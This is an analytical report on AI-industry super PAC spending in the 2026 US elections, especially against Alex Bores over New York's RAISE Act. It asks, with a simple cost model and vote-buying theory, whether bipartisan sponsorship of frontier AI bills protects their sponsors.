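# Bipartisan sponsorship of AI bills as protection against election spending

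## Who sponsors frontier AI bills, and how can outside groups spend against them?

Since August 2025, investors and executives in the American AI industry have put more than $80 million into groups that support politicians friendly to the industry and oppose those who want stricter rules for it. The first politician these groups opposed was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly. Bores was one of the two legislators behind the RAISE Act, a state law that requires the largest AI developers to write safety plans. On November 17, 2025, a group called Leading the Future announced that it would campaign against him in his run for Congress in Manhattan. Its leaders accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025).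 Bores (2026) wrote in *The Nation* that the group first pledged "millions" against him and raised that to at least $10 million three weeks later.

A lawmaker who expects such an attack might look for a cosponsor in the other party. If a Democrat and a Republican sponsor the same bill, a group that wants friends in both parties has to choose which sponsor to oppose, and it may anger that sponsor's party. Any protection for the sponsor's seat is separate from protection for the bill. A sponsor can stay in office even if the bill fails, and a bill can also become law while its sponsor is still campaigning, as happened in New York. The governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025), about a month after Leading the Future named Bores as a target.

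### Sponsors, primaries and super PACs

The *lead sponsor* of a bill is the legislator who introduces it and whom the public connects with it. A *cosponsor* adds their name to a bill that someone else introduced, on the first day or months later, and need not do much else. California calls the lead sponsor the author, and Utah uses the term chief sponsor. A state bill commonly has one lead sponsor in each chamber. For the RAISE Act, these were Bores in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the Senate. News reports, including NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, often describe Bores as having "co-sponsored" the act, which understates his role.

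The RAISE Act is a *frontier AI bill*, one that imposes duties such as safety plans, audits or incident reports on the developers of the most capable AI models. Bills about deepfakes or hiring software are not frontier AI bills, and the industry does not fight them in the same way.

Bores was seeking the seat of Jerry Nadler, a retiring Democrat, in New York's 12th congressional district. It is a *safe seat*, meaning one party is almost certain to win it, so the deciding contest is the *primary*, the earlier election in which a party's voters pick their candidate. Anyone who wanted to keep Bores out of Congress had to defeat him in the Democratic primary, months before the general election.

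Outside groups usually spend against a bill's sponsors through a *super PAC*, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. A super PAC buys its own advertising and mail. When these urge people to vote for or against a named candidate, the committee reports the cost as an *independent expenditure* and records whether it supports or opposes the candidate.

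Spending for candidates and spending against them overlap, because money that supports one candidate often hurts a rival. In Florida's 25th district, one AI super PAC spent about $857,000 for the Republican Scott Singer and $740,000 against the Republican Daniel Franzese, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, part of an online tracker of election spending. Counting only opposition spending therefore misses groups that finance a sponsor's challenger.

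Super PACs must name their donors, but nonprofits organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code don't have to. These nonprofits can run their own issue campaigns or give money to a super PAC, whose filing then names the nonprofit but not its donors. Both of the main AI networks have an affiliated nonprofit of this kind.

### The two main networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* that its two leaders come from opposite parties. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. Zac Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's campaign and heads a consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee. Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose success Leading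 the Future's founders hoped to repeat. In 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat, in California's Senate primary and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, also a Democrat.

The network spends through *party arms*, affiliated super PACs that are each active in only one party's races. Think Big spends in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. Another committee, Building the Future, began running ads in October 2026 for candidates who favor data centers.

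The party arms get most of their money from the lead committee. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, American Mission raised $250,000 on its own and spent $16.3 million, while Think Big raised $5.5 million and spent $18.7 million. Four people supplied $75 million of the $80.8 million that the whole network raised: Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. A Republican who objects to American Mission is therefore objecting to the same donors who fund Think Big. Separate arms can keep a Democratic advertisement from carrying a Republican-sounding sponsor line, but they can hardly hide the donors from party leaders.

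Leading the Future has announced a larger total, more than $125 million, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*. The difference might be pledges or money held by the affiliated nonprofit Build American AI, but outsiders cannot check this because the nonprofit does not disclose its donors.

The network chiefly wants *preemption*, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. At the launch, Vlasto and Moffatt complained of opponents who would "erect a patchwork of regulation". Earlier that year, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported a ten-year ban on state AI rules, which the Senate rejected after members of both parties objected. The network backs candidates in both parties who share its view. Its reported opposition spending, $8.2 million, went against Bores.

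Public First, the rival network, formed in response to Leading the Future and copied its structure. It campaigns for AI safety rules, transparency and stronger government oversight. Jobs and Democracy PAC spends in Democratic races under Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Defending Our Values spends in Republican races under Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. A nonprofit, Public First Action, sits above both super PACs. Its only disclosed donor is the AI company Anthropic, which gave it $20 million. Anthropic employees gave about $3.2 million more directly to the super PACs, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Critics suspect Anthropic of backing rules that would suit its own business, and Citation Needed repeats this charge when it describes the network.

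By October 2026, Public First's committees had spent $23.3 million, including $13.2 million to support Bores. This makes it harder to draw lessons from his race and others like it, because a sponsor who survives an attack may owe it to a Republican partner on the bill or to a friendly super PAC with more money than the hostile one.

Meta runs separate committees. Axios reported that Meta put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project to fight state AI bills. Citing the *New York Times*, Axios also reported that Meta was putting $65 million into Forge the Future, which supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which supports Democrats. Meta has also promised tens of millions of dollars to a committee for state races in California.

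### How far sponsorship has crossed party lines

*Cross-party sponsorship* means that members of both major parties sponsor the same bill, but politicians also use the word "bipartisan" for much weaker arrangements. In its strongest form, a Democrat and a Republican lead the bill together. Congress records one member as the sponsor and all others as cosponsors, so identifying who leads a bill requires looking beyond the official list to who announces the bill and who lobbies for it afterwards.

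The FRONTIER Act is the clearest case by that standard. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026, and two more members of each party joined them that day. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) includes all six members' reasons. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the bill was waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

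An older Senate example is S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, as cosponsor, according to U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). A year later, the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote in a joint letter that Solender (2026) obtained for *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The bill would require developers of advanced systems to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over materials on request, potentially including code, model weights and training data, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

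Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, signed on to S 2938 in March 2026, and in June she and Blumenthal were still its only cosponsors. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her support might matter more than most because she sits on the committee that has the bill and chairs one of its subcommittees, but that industry opposition might still stop the bill.

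A weaker form of cross-party sponsorship is the added name, where one party leads and somebody from the other signs. The "kill switch" bill is close to this. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, is the sponsor and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, the sole cosponsor mentioned in Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Moran did more than sign, since he and Lieu announced the bill together in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). But by September it was Lieu whom Solender found promoting it in public, and a voter in Moran's district could easily never hear that he had a part in it. (Carson, of Public First, endorsed the bill in his other job as president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.)

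The RAISE Act also had Republican sponsors. The amended Senate bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), lists thirteen senators. Two of them, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, are Republicans, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. FastDemocracy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* lists the Republicans Keith Brown and Michael Tannousis among the Assembly cosponsors. The first lawmaker whom Leading the Future attacked therefore had at least four Republican sponsors on his bill, and their support did not prevent the attack. This case is weak evidence that cross-party sponsorship fails in general. The group was opposing a Democrat among Democratic voters, and four state legislators with no leading role in the bill gave it little reason to fear trouble with Republicans in Washington.

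A bill that one party sponsors and some members of the other vote for offers even weaker protection. California's SB 53 had two sponsors, the Democrats Scott Wiener and Susan Rubio. The state Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* show that the bill then dealt only with whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, so the vote did not show unanimous support for frontier AI rules. Legislators added the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents later. Assembly amendments of September 5 finalized those duties, according to the floor analysis in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. An intermediate draft had also required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

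The parties divided on the finished bill, though not completely. The Assembly passed it 59 to 7, with 14 members not voting, and the Senate agreed 29 to 8. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists at least four Republicans among the Assembly's yes votes: Diane Dixon, Kate Sanchez, Jeff Gonzalez and Natasha Johnson. Their votes helped show that the law had wider appeal, but they came at the very end and made no Republican an author of the bill, so a group looking for somebody to punish would still have thought first of Wiener.

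Utah's HB 286 had no bipartisan sponsorship. Republicans Doug Fiefia and Michael McKell led it in the House and Senate, respectively. The first substitute, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), combined safety plans for frontier models with child protection plans for large chatbots. The Utah House of Representatives (2026) recorded that a House committee endorsed it 8 to 0, with two members absent. The bill never became law. Utah PTA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) lists it as filed in the House, with a last action on March 6.

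New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026. The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, repealed the text that Bores and Gounardes had passed and replaced it with a new version under the same name. The table shows the status of all six bills, with the federal ones as of September 2026.

| Bill | Sponsors and parties | Main duties | Votes and status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
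| RAISE Act (New York, S 6953 / A 6453) | Led by Gounardes (D) and Bores (D); Republican cosponsors include Borrello, Palumbo, Brown and Tannousis | Largest developers write safety and security protocols for severe risks | Signed December 19, 2025; replaced by a new text in 2026 | New York State Senate |
| SB 53 (California) | Wiener (D), Rubio (D) | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents; protect whistleblowers | Senate 37–0 on an early version; final votes Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8; signed September 29, 2025 | LegiScan |
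| HB 286 (Utah) | Fiefia (R), McKell (R) | Publish safety and child protection plans; report incidents within 15 days; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million | House committee 8–0, two absent; died in the House, March 2026 | Utah Legislature |
| S. 2938 (U.S. Senate) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D); Blackburn (R) added later | Take part in Energy Department testing; fines of at least $1 million a day | In the Commerce Committee | U.S. Congress |
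| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin (R); Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam (D) | Transparency reports, incident reports and annual audits, rising with the developer's size | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee | LegiScan |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down a system; obey Homeland Security orders to do so | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Office of Rep. Ted Lieu |

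The state bills differ more in their sponsors' parties than in the duties they impose. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. The Utah bill used the same two thresholds. Both texts treat an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. If the industry treated Fiefia differently from Wiener or Bores, the wording of the bills would explain little of the difference.

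If industry groups leave the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors alone, bipartisan sponsorship is one possible reason, and the bill's preemption of state law is another. The bill would require the largest developers to pay a licensed outside body to assess their models continuously, and it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But it would also stop states from imposing new duties of their own on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, as the kind of law the preemption clause is aimed at. Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, praised the bill for avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork", and Vlasto and Moffatt made nearly the same complaint when they launched Leading the Future.

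## Why would sponsors from both parties make an attack more expensive?

For a group that wants friends in both parties, an attack makes sense only if it expects to gain more than it pays, counting what it loses in the sponsor's party. Put as a rule, the group attacks a sponsor when

q(S + D) > c + r

This is an illustrative model made for this text. No super PAC has published such a formula, and nobody has measured its terms. Apart from q, which is a probability, they are all amounts of money:

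- q is the chance that the attack changes the result, so that a sponsor who would have won loses.
- S is what it is worth to the group to have somebody else in the seat.
- D is what it is worth to frighten other lawmakers who might sponsor similar bills.
- c is the cost of the race, mostly advertising and mail.
- r is the retaliation cost, meaning the access, donors and goodwill that the group loses in the sponsor's party.

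The case for cross-party sponsorship depends mainly on r. A group that needed only one party would pay only for the advertising when it attacked members of the other, so the argument applies only to groups that work with both parties, as the AI networks do.

### How much is fear worth?

The Bores race suggests that D can be much larger than S. Bores lost the June 2026 primary to Micah Lasher, who had also cosponsored the RAISE Act and who supports a moratorium on new data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Leading the Future spent about $8 million, though it could not have known in November 2025 who would win the crowded primary. If S was close to zero and q was one half, an attack costing that much would pay only if D was above $16 million, even with no retaliation.

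The group may have seen a bigger difference between the two men than their shared sponsorship suggests. CNBC reported that it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger RAISE Act than the one the governor signed, and that it says it supports the signed version. Removing a lead sponsor who wants to go further might be worth more than removing a cosponsor. But Molly White, an independent researcher who follows the industry's spending, said before the primary that "one fairly junior congressperson is not likely to have an enormous impact" on AI rules. She thought the super PACs were largely "sending a message to other candidates" (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Two years earlier, a former employee of the crypto company Coinbase had described Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, in similar terms to the journalist Charles Duhigg: "It's about hitting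 politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection" (Axios, *Silicon Valley's political muscles*, 2024).

Economists have studied when other politicians should believe such a message. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) models a pressure group that deals with a series of officials, one at a time. The group offers each official money for a favor and can punish those who refuse, although punishing costs money and brings no direct return. A few groups are "tough" and always punish. The rest would rather save the money, but officials can't tell which kind they face. If a group lets a single refusal pass, officials learn that it isn't tough, and later ones charge it more for their favors. So even a reluctant group has reason to punish, especially early on, when it still has many officials to deal with. In one example with ten officials,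 the group would certainly punish any of the first six who refused, and would punish less reliably after that. By this logic, D is largest for a new group with many elections ahead of it. Leading the Future fit that description when it named Bores as a target three months after its launch.

A threat can also work without any attack. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, describe a group that contributes $2,000 to the stronger candidate in a race and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses its request. In their model, she then supports the group as much as she would for a $12,000 contribution, and the group never spends the $10,000. A year with few attacks on sponsors could therefore mean that sponsors are safe, or that threats have led lawmakers to stop sponsoring bills.

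### A worked example

Suppose that four members of Party A sponsor a frontier AI bill. The numbers are invented, and dollar amounts are in millions. If q is 0.5, S is 4 and D is 16, the expected gain from attacking any one sponsor is 0.5 × (4 + 16) = 10. Each race costs 6. Party A does not much mind when outside groups attack its members, so r is only 1. The total cost is 7, and the group comes out ahead by 3 whichever sponsor it attacks.

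Now two members of Party B replace two of the four sponsors. Party B controls committees that the group needs, and its leaders hold grudges, so r is 8 for an attack on one of its members.

| Sponsor | Expected gain, q(S + D) | Cost of race, c | Retaliation cost, r | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A member | 10 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Party B member | 10 | 6 | 8 | −4 |

The group leaves the Party B sponsors alone because their own party protects them. For the two remaining Party A sponsors nothing has changed, and an attack on either still pays. Their position may even be worse. If the group can afford one attack and picks at random among the sponsors worth attacking, each of them now has a one in two chance of being the target, up from one in four. (Had the Party B members joined without anybody leaving, the chance would have stayed at one in four.)

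The protection extends to Party A's sponsors only if one of the other terms in their row changes substantially.

The most direct reason would be that Party B retaliates when the group attacks a Party A sponsor. That retaliation would have to be at least 3, compared with the 8 that Party B imposes for an attack on one of its own. A Party B sponsor who needs a partner to pass the bill has a reason to retaliate, but the party has much less reason to. In a competitive district, Party B wants the Party A member to lose. In a safe seat, it has no chance of winning and may not care which member of Party A holds the seat. Retaliation is more likely to come from the Party B sponsor than from party leaders, so that sponsor's own power matters. A committee chair could retaliate heavily for an attack on a cosponsor, while a new member with no post probably couldn't.

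An attack might also frighten only one party. If the group attacks Party A's sponsors and visibly spares Party B's, lawmakers in Party B may conclude that they are safe. In the model by Dal Bó and colleagues, sparing one official who refuses ruins the group's reputation with all later ones, but real lawmakers might conclude only that the group is tough on Party A and not on Party B. If half of D came from frightening Party B, losing that half lowers D to 8 and the expected gain to 6, so an attack that costs 7 is no longer worthwhile. This seems the more plausible way for a partner to help, but it fails if the bill needs Party A's votes to pass. The group can then stop the bill by frightening Party A alone, so losing the other half of D may not matter.

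Voters could also deter an attack. If they like lawmakers who work across parties, attacks on such lawmakers will succeed less often, but in this example q would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.35 to deter one. Primary voters might instead resent the partnership, which would raise q. The partner's ability to carry on with the bill after the sponsor loses helps little. It lowers S, but even with S at zero the expected gain is 8, still more than the cost.

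### One visible defeat may be enough

The rule treats the attack on each sponsor as a separate decision, which makes cross-party coalitions look better protected than they are. A group that mainly wants to frighten people does not need to defeat every sponsor, or even attack most of them. It can choose the sponsor who offers the largest gain after costs and rely on news coverage to spread the fear. A second defeat would probably add less fear than the first. Adding well-protected sponsors does not protect the weakest one, whom the attacker is looking for.

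A larger coalition can even make it easier for an attacker to find a vulnerable sponsor. Suppose that each sponsor has a 20% chance of being an easy target, perhaps because of a scandal, a strong challenger or an empty campaign account, and that these chances are independent. The chance that the attacker finds at least one easy target is 36% with two sponsors and 74% with six. An individual sponsor may still be safer in the larger coalition, since the attacker has more people to choose from, but the coalition is more likely to lose at least one member.

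The strongest argument against relying on cross-party sponsorship is that an attacker can pick whichever sponsor is cheapest to defeat. There are only partial answers to this. One is that defeating the cheapest target may not frighten other lawmakers much. A lawmaker with a safe margin and plenty of money learns little from the defeat of a colleague who had neither, and a Republican may learn little from the defeat of a Democrat. Leading the Future did not choose a cheap race for its first attack. The two main networks spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026).

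Other lawmakers also have to believe that the group caused the defeat. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Encode AI favors AI safety rules, so Calvin had reason to play down the group's success. If he is right, though, the attack helped its target, and a lawmaker who studied the race would be less frightened than one who saw only the result.

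### Why a larger majority can be cheaper to hold

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two opposed groups that pay legislators for their votes. One group builds a coalition, and its rival then gets a last chance to break it. In the model, the first group can often save money by buying more votes than it needs, which seems to favor large coalitions.

Take nine legislators who are indifferent to the bill, a majority of five, and a rival with 90 to spend. If the first group holds exactly five votes, the rival can win by taking any one of them. The group therefore has to pay every member of its coalition 90, enough to match the rival's whole budget, and the total is 5 × 90 = 450. If it holds all nine votes, the rival has to take five. The group now needs only to make sure that any five legislators together cost 90, which works out at 18 each, and the total is 9 × 18 =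 162. (Both figures ignore the small extra payment that would settle a tie.)

For the coalitions in between, if the rival has to take m votes, the group pays 90/m to each of its 4 + m members. Six votes cost 270, seven cost 210 and eight cost 180. Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, explain that the payments should be equal, with no "soft spots", because the rival will go after the cheapest members and any money spent on making the others more expensive is wasted.

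The saving is smaller when legislators dislike the bill, because the group must also pay each new member to overcome that dislike. If this took 40 per legislator, the cheapest coalition under Fehrler and Schneider's formula would be seven votes, which would cost 490, compared with 522 for all nine. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found a mistake in the theory's original condition for when a bare majority is cheapest. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted the correction and fixed the condition by adding an assumption. The correction doesn't change the arithmetic for nine indifferent legislators.

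People do buy larger majorities when they play this game, though not very efficiently. Fehrler and Schneider had students in Zurich play the two groups, with seven computerized legislators. In a scenario where the best strategy was to pay all seven a total of 25, the students who moved first made offers to 5.6 legislators on average and offered 69 in total. The theory accounted for 42% of the variation in the number of offers across five such scenarios, but only 10% when both groups moved at the same time. Some economists consider simultaneous moves more realistic for lobbying, since nothing stops a rival from approaching legislators early. The original order of moves fits sponsorship reasonably well, because sponsors' names are on the bill before the super PAC picks a target.

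The result is hard to apply to sponsors because it depends on how many people the rival has to win over. In the voting example, that number rises from one to five as the coalition grows, which is the only reason the large coalition is cheaper. An attacker who wants one visible defeat has to defeat only one sponsor, whether the bill has five or nine. Protecting every sponsor against a rival with 90 to spend would cost the bill's supporters 450 for five sponsors, as before, but 810 for nine.

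The vote-buying model also leaves out punishment. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, list the model among theories in which interest groups influence politicians only through offers. A politician can refuse an offer and be no worse off, but can't refuse a negative advertisement. Their own model includes both bribes and punishments, such as smear campaigns and hostile advertising. In it, threats make public office less attractive to able people. Some people frightened by attacks may therefore be missing from records of bill sponsors because they decided not to run.

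The result does apply to the vote on the bill itself. To defeat a bill on the floor, a group has to change enough votes to remove the bill's majority, and broad support in both parties makes that expensive. Cross-party support could therefore protect the bill more than its sponsors, at least until someone who can block it alone gets involved.

### Four predictions

If the argument for cross-party sponsorship is right, the record should show four things.

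1. Outside groups attack sponsors of cross-party bills less often than sponsors of one-party bills. The fair comparison is between sponsors who were equally prominent and equally easy to reach in an election, since a group has little opportunity to punish a lawmaker who isn't on the ballot.

2. When they do attack, they choose sponsors from the party with the lower retaliation cost. Even on a bill with a leader from each party, one leader would face opposition spending and the other would not.

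3. In the party with the higher retaliation cost, they support friends and do not oppose enemies. Chamon and Kaplan found a related habit in House elections from 1984 to 1990. Political committees that divided their money between the parties very rarely gave to both candidates in the same race. Paying for a sponsor's challenger counts as opposing the sponsor here.

4. Pressure moves from the sponsor's seat to the bill. A group that finds the sponsors too expensive to attack can ask a committee chair, a party leader or a governor to delay the bill or weaken it. This costs far less than a campaign and angers fewer people, and a single official may be enough. Before signing the RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul got lawmakers to accept changes to it, as CNBC reported. A sponsor could come through such a fight with the seat intact and very little left of the bill.

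## Whom did the AI super PACs oppose in 2026?

Leading the Future spent money in 50 races in the 2026 elections and opposed one candidate, Alex Bores. The main record of its spending is Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*, a tracker run by Molly White. As of December 6, 2026, the network had spent $37.6 million: $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.6 million supporting Democrats and $8.2 million opposing Bores. It had reported no spending against any Republican.

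The pattern already existed on July 9, two weeks after Bores lost his primary, when Citation Needed counted $24.7 million in spending by the network. By December the network had spent about $13 million more, nearly all of it to support candidates, including about $9.5 million for Republicans.

Public First, the rival network, opposed only Republicans. By October 22, it had spent $23.3 million in 14 races, including about $838,000 against two House candidates, Daniel Franzese in Florida and Briscoe Cain in Texas, according to Citation Needed. By December 1, its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, had also spent $599,445 against a third Republican, Colorado congressman Gabe Evans, according to the *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* from Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Adding the Republican arm's figures from Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* brings the network's total spending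 to about $26.4 million, of which $1.4 million went to opposing candidates.

The table gives both networks' spending in millions of dollars.

| Network and date | For Democrats | For Republicans | Against Democrats | Against Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, July 9 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 0 | Citation Needed |
| Leading the Future, December 6 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 8.2 | 0 | Citation Needed |
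| Public First, October 22 | 15.6 | 6.5 | 0 | 0.8 | Citation Needed |
| Public First, December 1 | 17.9 | 7.0 | 0 | 1.4 | Transformer |

Citation Needed put Public First's support for Bores at $13.2 million and Transformer put it at $15.0 million, so part of the rise between October and December in the table is probably a difference in counting. The filings contain many near-identical entries, such as five digital advertising purchases of exactly $114,285 on June 16, and one tracker may treat as duplicates what the other counts as separate purchases. The conclusions below are the same with either figure.

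### The primary in New York's 12th district

An early advertisement against Bores targeted his bill, the RAISE Act, arguing that laws like it would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, reported its first expense against him, for $118,350, on December 10, 2025. That expense is the oldest entry in Transformer's list of spending by AI super PACs.

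By the end of March, Think Big had spent about $2.4 million against Bores. Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC, which had started supporting him only in mid-February, had spent about $470,000, roughly a fifth as much. It was unclear whether the spending was working. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported on polls that Public First and Leading the Future had each commissioned and shared with the publication, and only Public First's showed Bores ahead.

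His supporters caught up later in the spring. In early June, Transformer counted $5.5 million for Bores and $4.2 million against him. The money for him included $1.9 million from You Can Push Back and about $580,000 from Dream NYC. Both sides spent heavily in the last weeks. On June 16, a week before the vote, Jobs and Democracy PAC reported about $1.3 million for television, newspaper and digital advertising and a billboard truck. Think Big nearly doubled its total to finish at $8.2 million, less than the $10 million that Leading the Future had pledged. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put the total support for Bores from groups that favor stricter rules at $19 million.

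Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, won on June 23 with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, and Jack Schlossberg was a distant third. Lasher had been the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had backed him with $10 million. No AI company spent much to elect him. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and pledged to pursue the same AI rules as Bores.

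It is unclear how much the $8.2 million contributed to this result. Bores lost to a favorite, more than twice as much AI money was spent supporting him as opposing him, and his allies think the backlash to the attack won him votes.

### Why Bores and not Lasher?

Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores, the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, and nothing against Lasher, who had cosponsored it. Both were Democrats from the same chamber, running before the same voters. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg he thought the network wanted politicians to learn that they should expect to become targets if they *lead* a push for AI rules without the industry's input.

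If Kovacevich is right, adding cosponsors to a bill does little to protect its lead sponsor. A partner can reduce the lead sponsor's risk only if a group might attack the partner instead, so a cosponsor whom no group would bother to attack doesn't help. A Republican who merely signs a Democrat's bill would then leave the Democrat as exposed as before, and would have to lead the bill jointly to share the risk.

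But this race is a poor guide to how cosponsors fare elsewhere. Lasher was ahead, so an attack on him was less likely to succeed. He and Bores were also rivals, so some of the votes either man lost would have gone to the other, and a group trying to stop both would have needed to help a third candidate beat them. Bores had also made the RAISE Act a large part of his campaign, as Common Dreams noted, and had wanted a stricter version than the governor signed. Any of these could explain why the network opposed Bores, and the race offers no way to separate them from his role as lead sponsor.

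Leading an AI bill did not always draw an attack, either. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and SB 1047, an earlier frontier AI bill that the governor vetoed, ran in 2026 for the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was leaving. Like Bores, he was a Democratic state legislator seeking an open safe seat. Transformer's *Think Big* lists every candidate that arm had supported or opposed by December 1, and the list includes neither Wiener nor any of his Democratic rivals.

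The network may have left Wiener alone because he was better known than Bores and looked harder to beat, or because it felt that one example was enough. His case therefore does not show that he was ever safe from attack, but it does weaken the claim that the network targeted everyone who led a bill.

### Are sponsors of cross-party bills safer?

Prediction 1 was that outside groups attack the sponsors of cross-party bills less often than the sponsors of one-party bills. Eleven members of Congress sponsored S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and neither network opposed any of them. This is weak support for the prediction, because probably few of the eleven could have been attacked in a primary over their bill.

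Hawley and Blumenthal were not up for election in 2026, and Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee, a state race. The other eight sponsored bills that came out on July 23, 2026, after five of them had already run in primaries in Texas, Indiana and California. At most three could therefore have faced a primary attack for sponsoring a cross-party bill: Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, Scott Franklin of Florida and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. An attack in the general election was still possible, but the AI networks were avoiding competitive races by then. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October.

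Those three and the three sponsors of state bills whose congressional races appear above, Bores, Lasher and Wiener, make six possible targets. If Leading the Future had picked its one target from the six at random, it would have missed the cross-party sponsors half the time, so the fact that it did not oppose them is weak evidence that cross-party sponsorship protects. The evidence is weaker still because the network named Bores eight months before the FRONTIER Act existed. The record also depends on what counts as a cross-party bill. Two Democrats led the RAISE Act, but it had Republican cosponsors, so under a loose definition the network's only target was the sponsor of a cross-party bill.

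The 2026 elections therefore provide almost no evidence about Prediction 1. A useful test would need several incumbents who had led a bipartisan bill for some time before facing a serious primary challenger.

### Did the networks avoid the party that could hurt them more?

Prediction 2 was that attackers choose sponsors from the party whose retaliation would hurt them less. Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress throughout the campaign, and Leading the Future wanted them to pass federal preemption. Angering Republicans should therefore have hurt it more than angering Democrats, and the only politician it attacked was a Democrat.

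That fits, but the network opposed only one candidate, so this is evidence from a single decision. The $8.2 million makes the difference between the parties look large only because the New York race was expensive. The network spent money on 50 candidates, 17 Democrats and 33 Republicans. If it had picked one of them at random to oppose, the chance of picking a Democrat would have been about one in three.

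Bores was also an unusual Democrat to attack. He held no federal office, and the seat he sought was so safe that the party would keep it whoever won the primary, so Democratic leaders had little reason to retaliate. Meanwhile, 11 of the 16 Democrats whom Think Big supported were sitting members of Congress. A policy of helping incumbents and attacking only outsiders would have produced the same record, regardless of which party was more dangerous.

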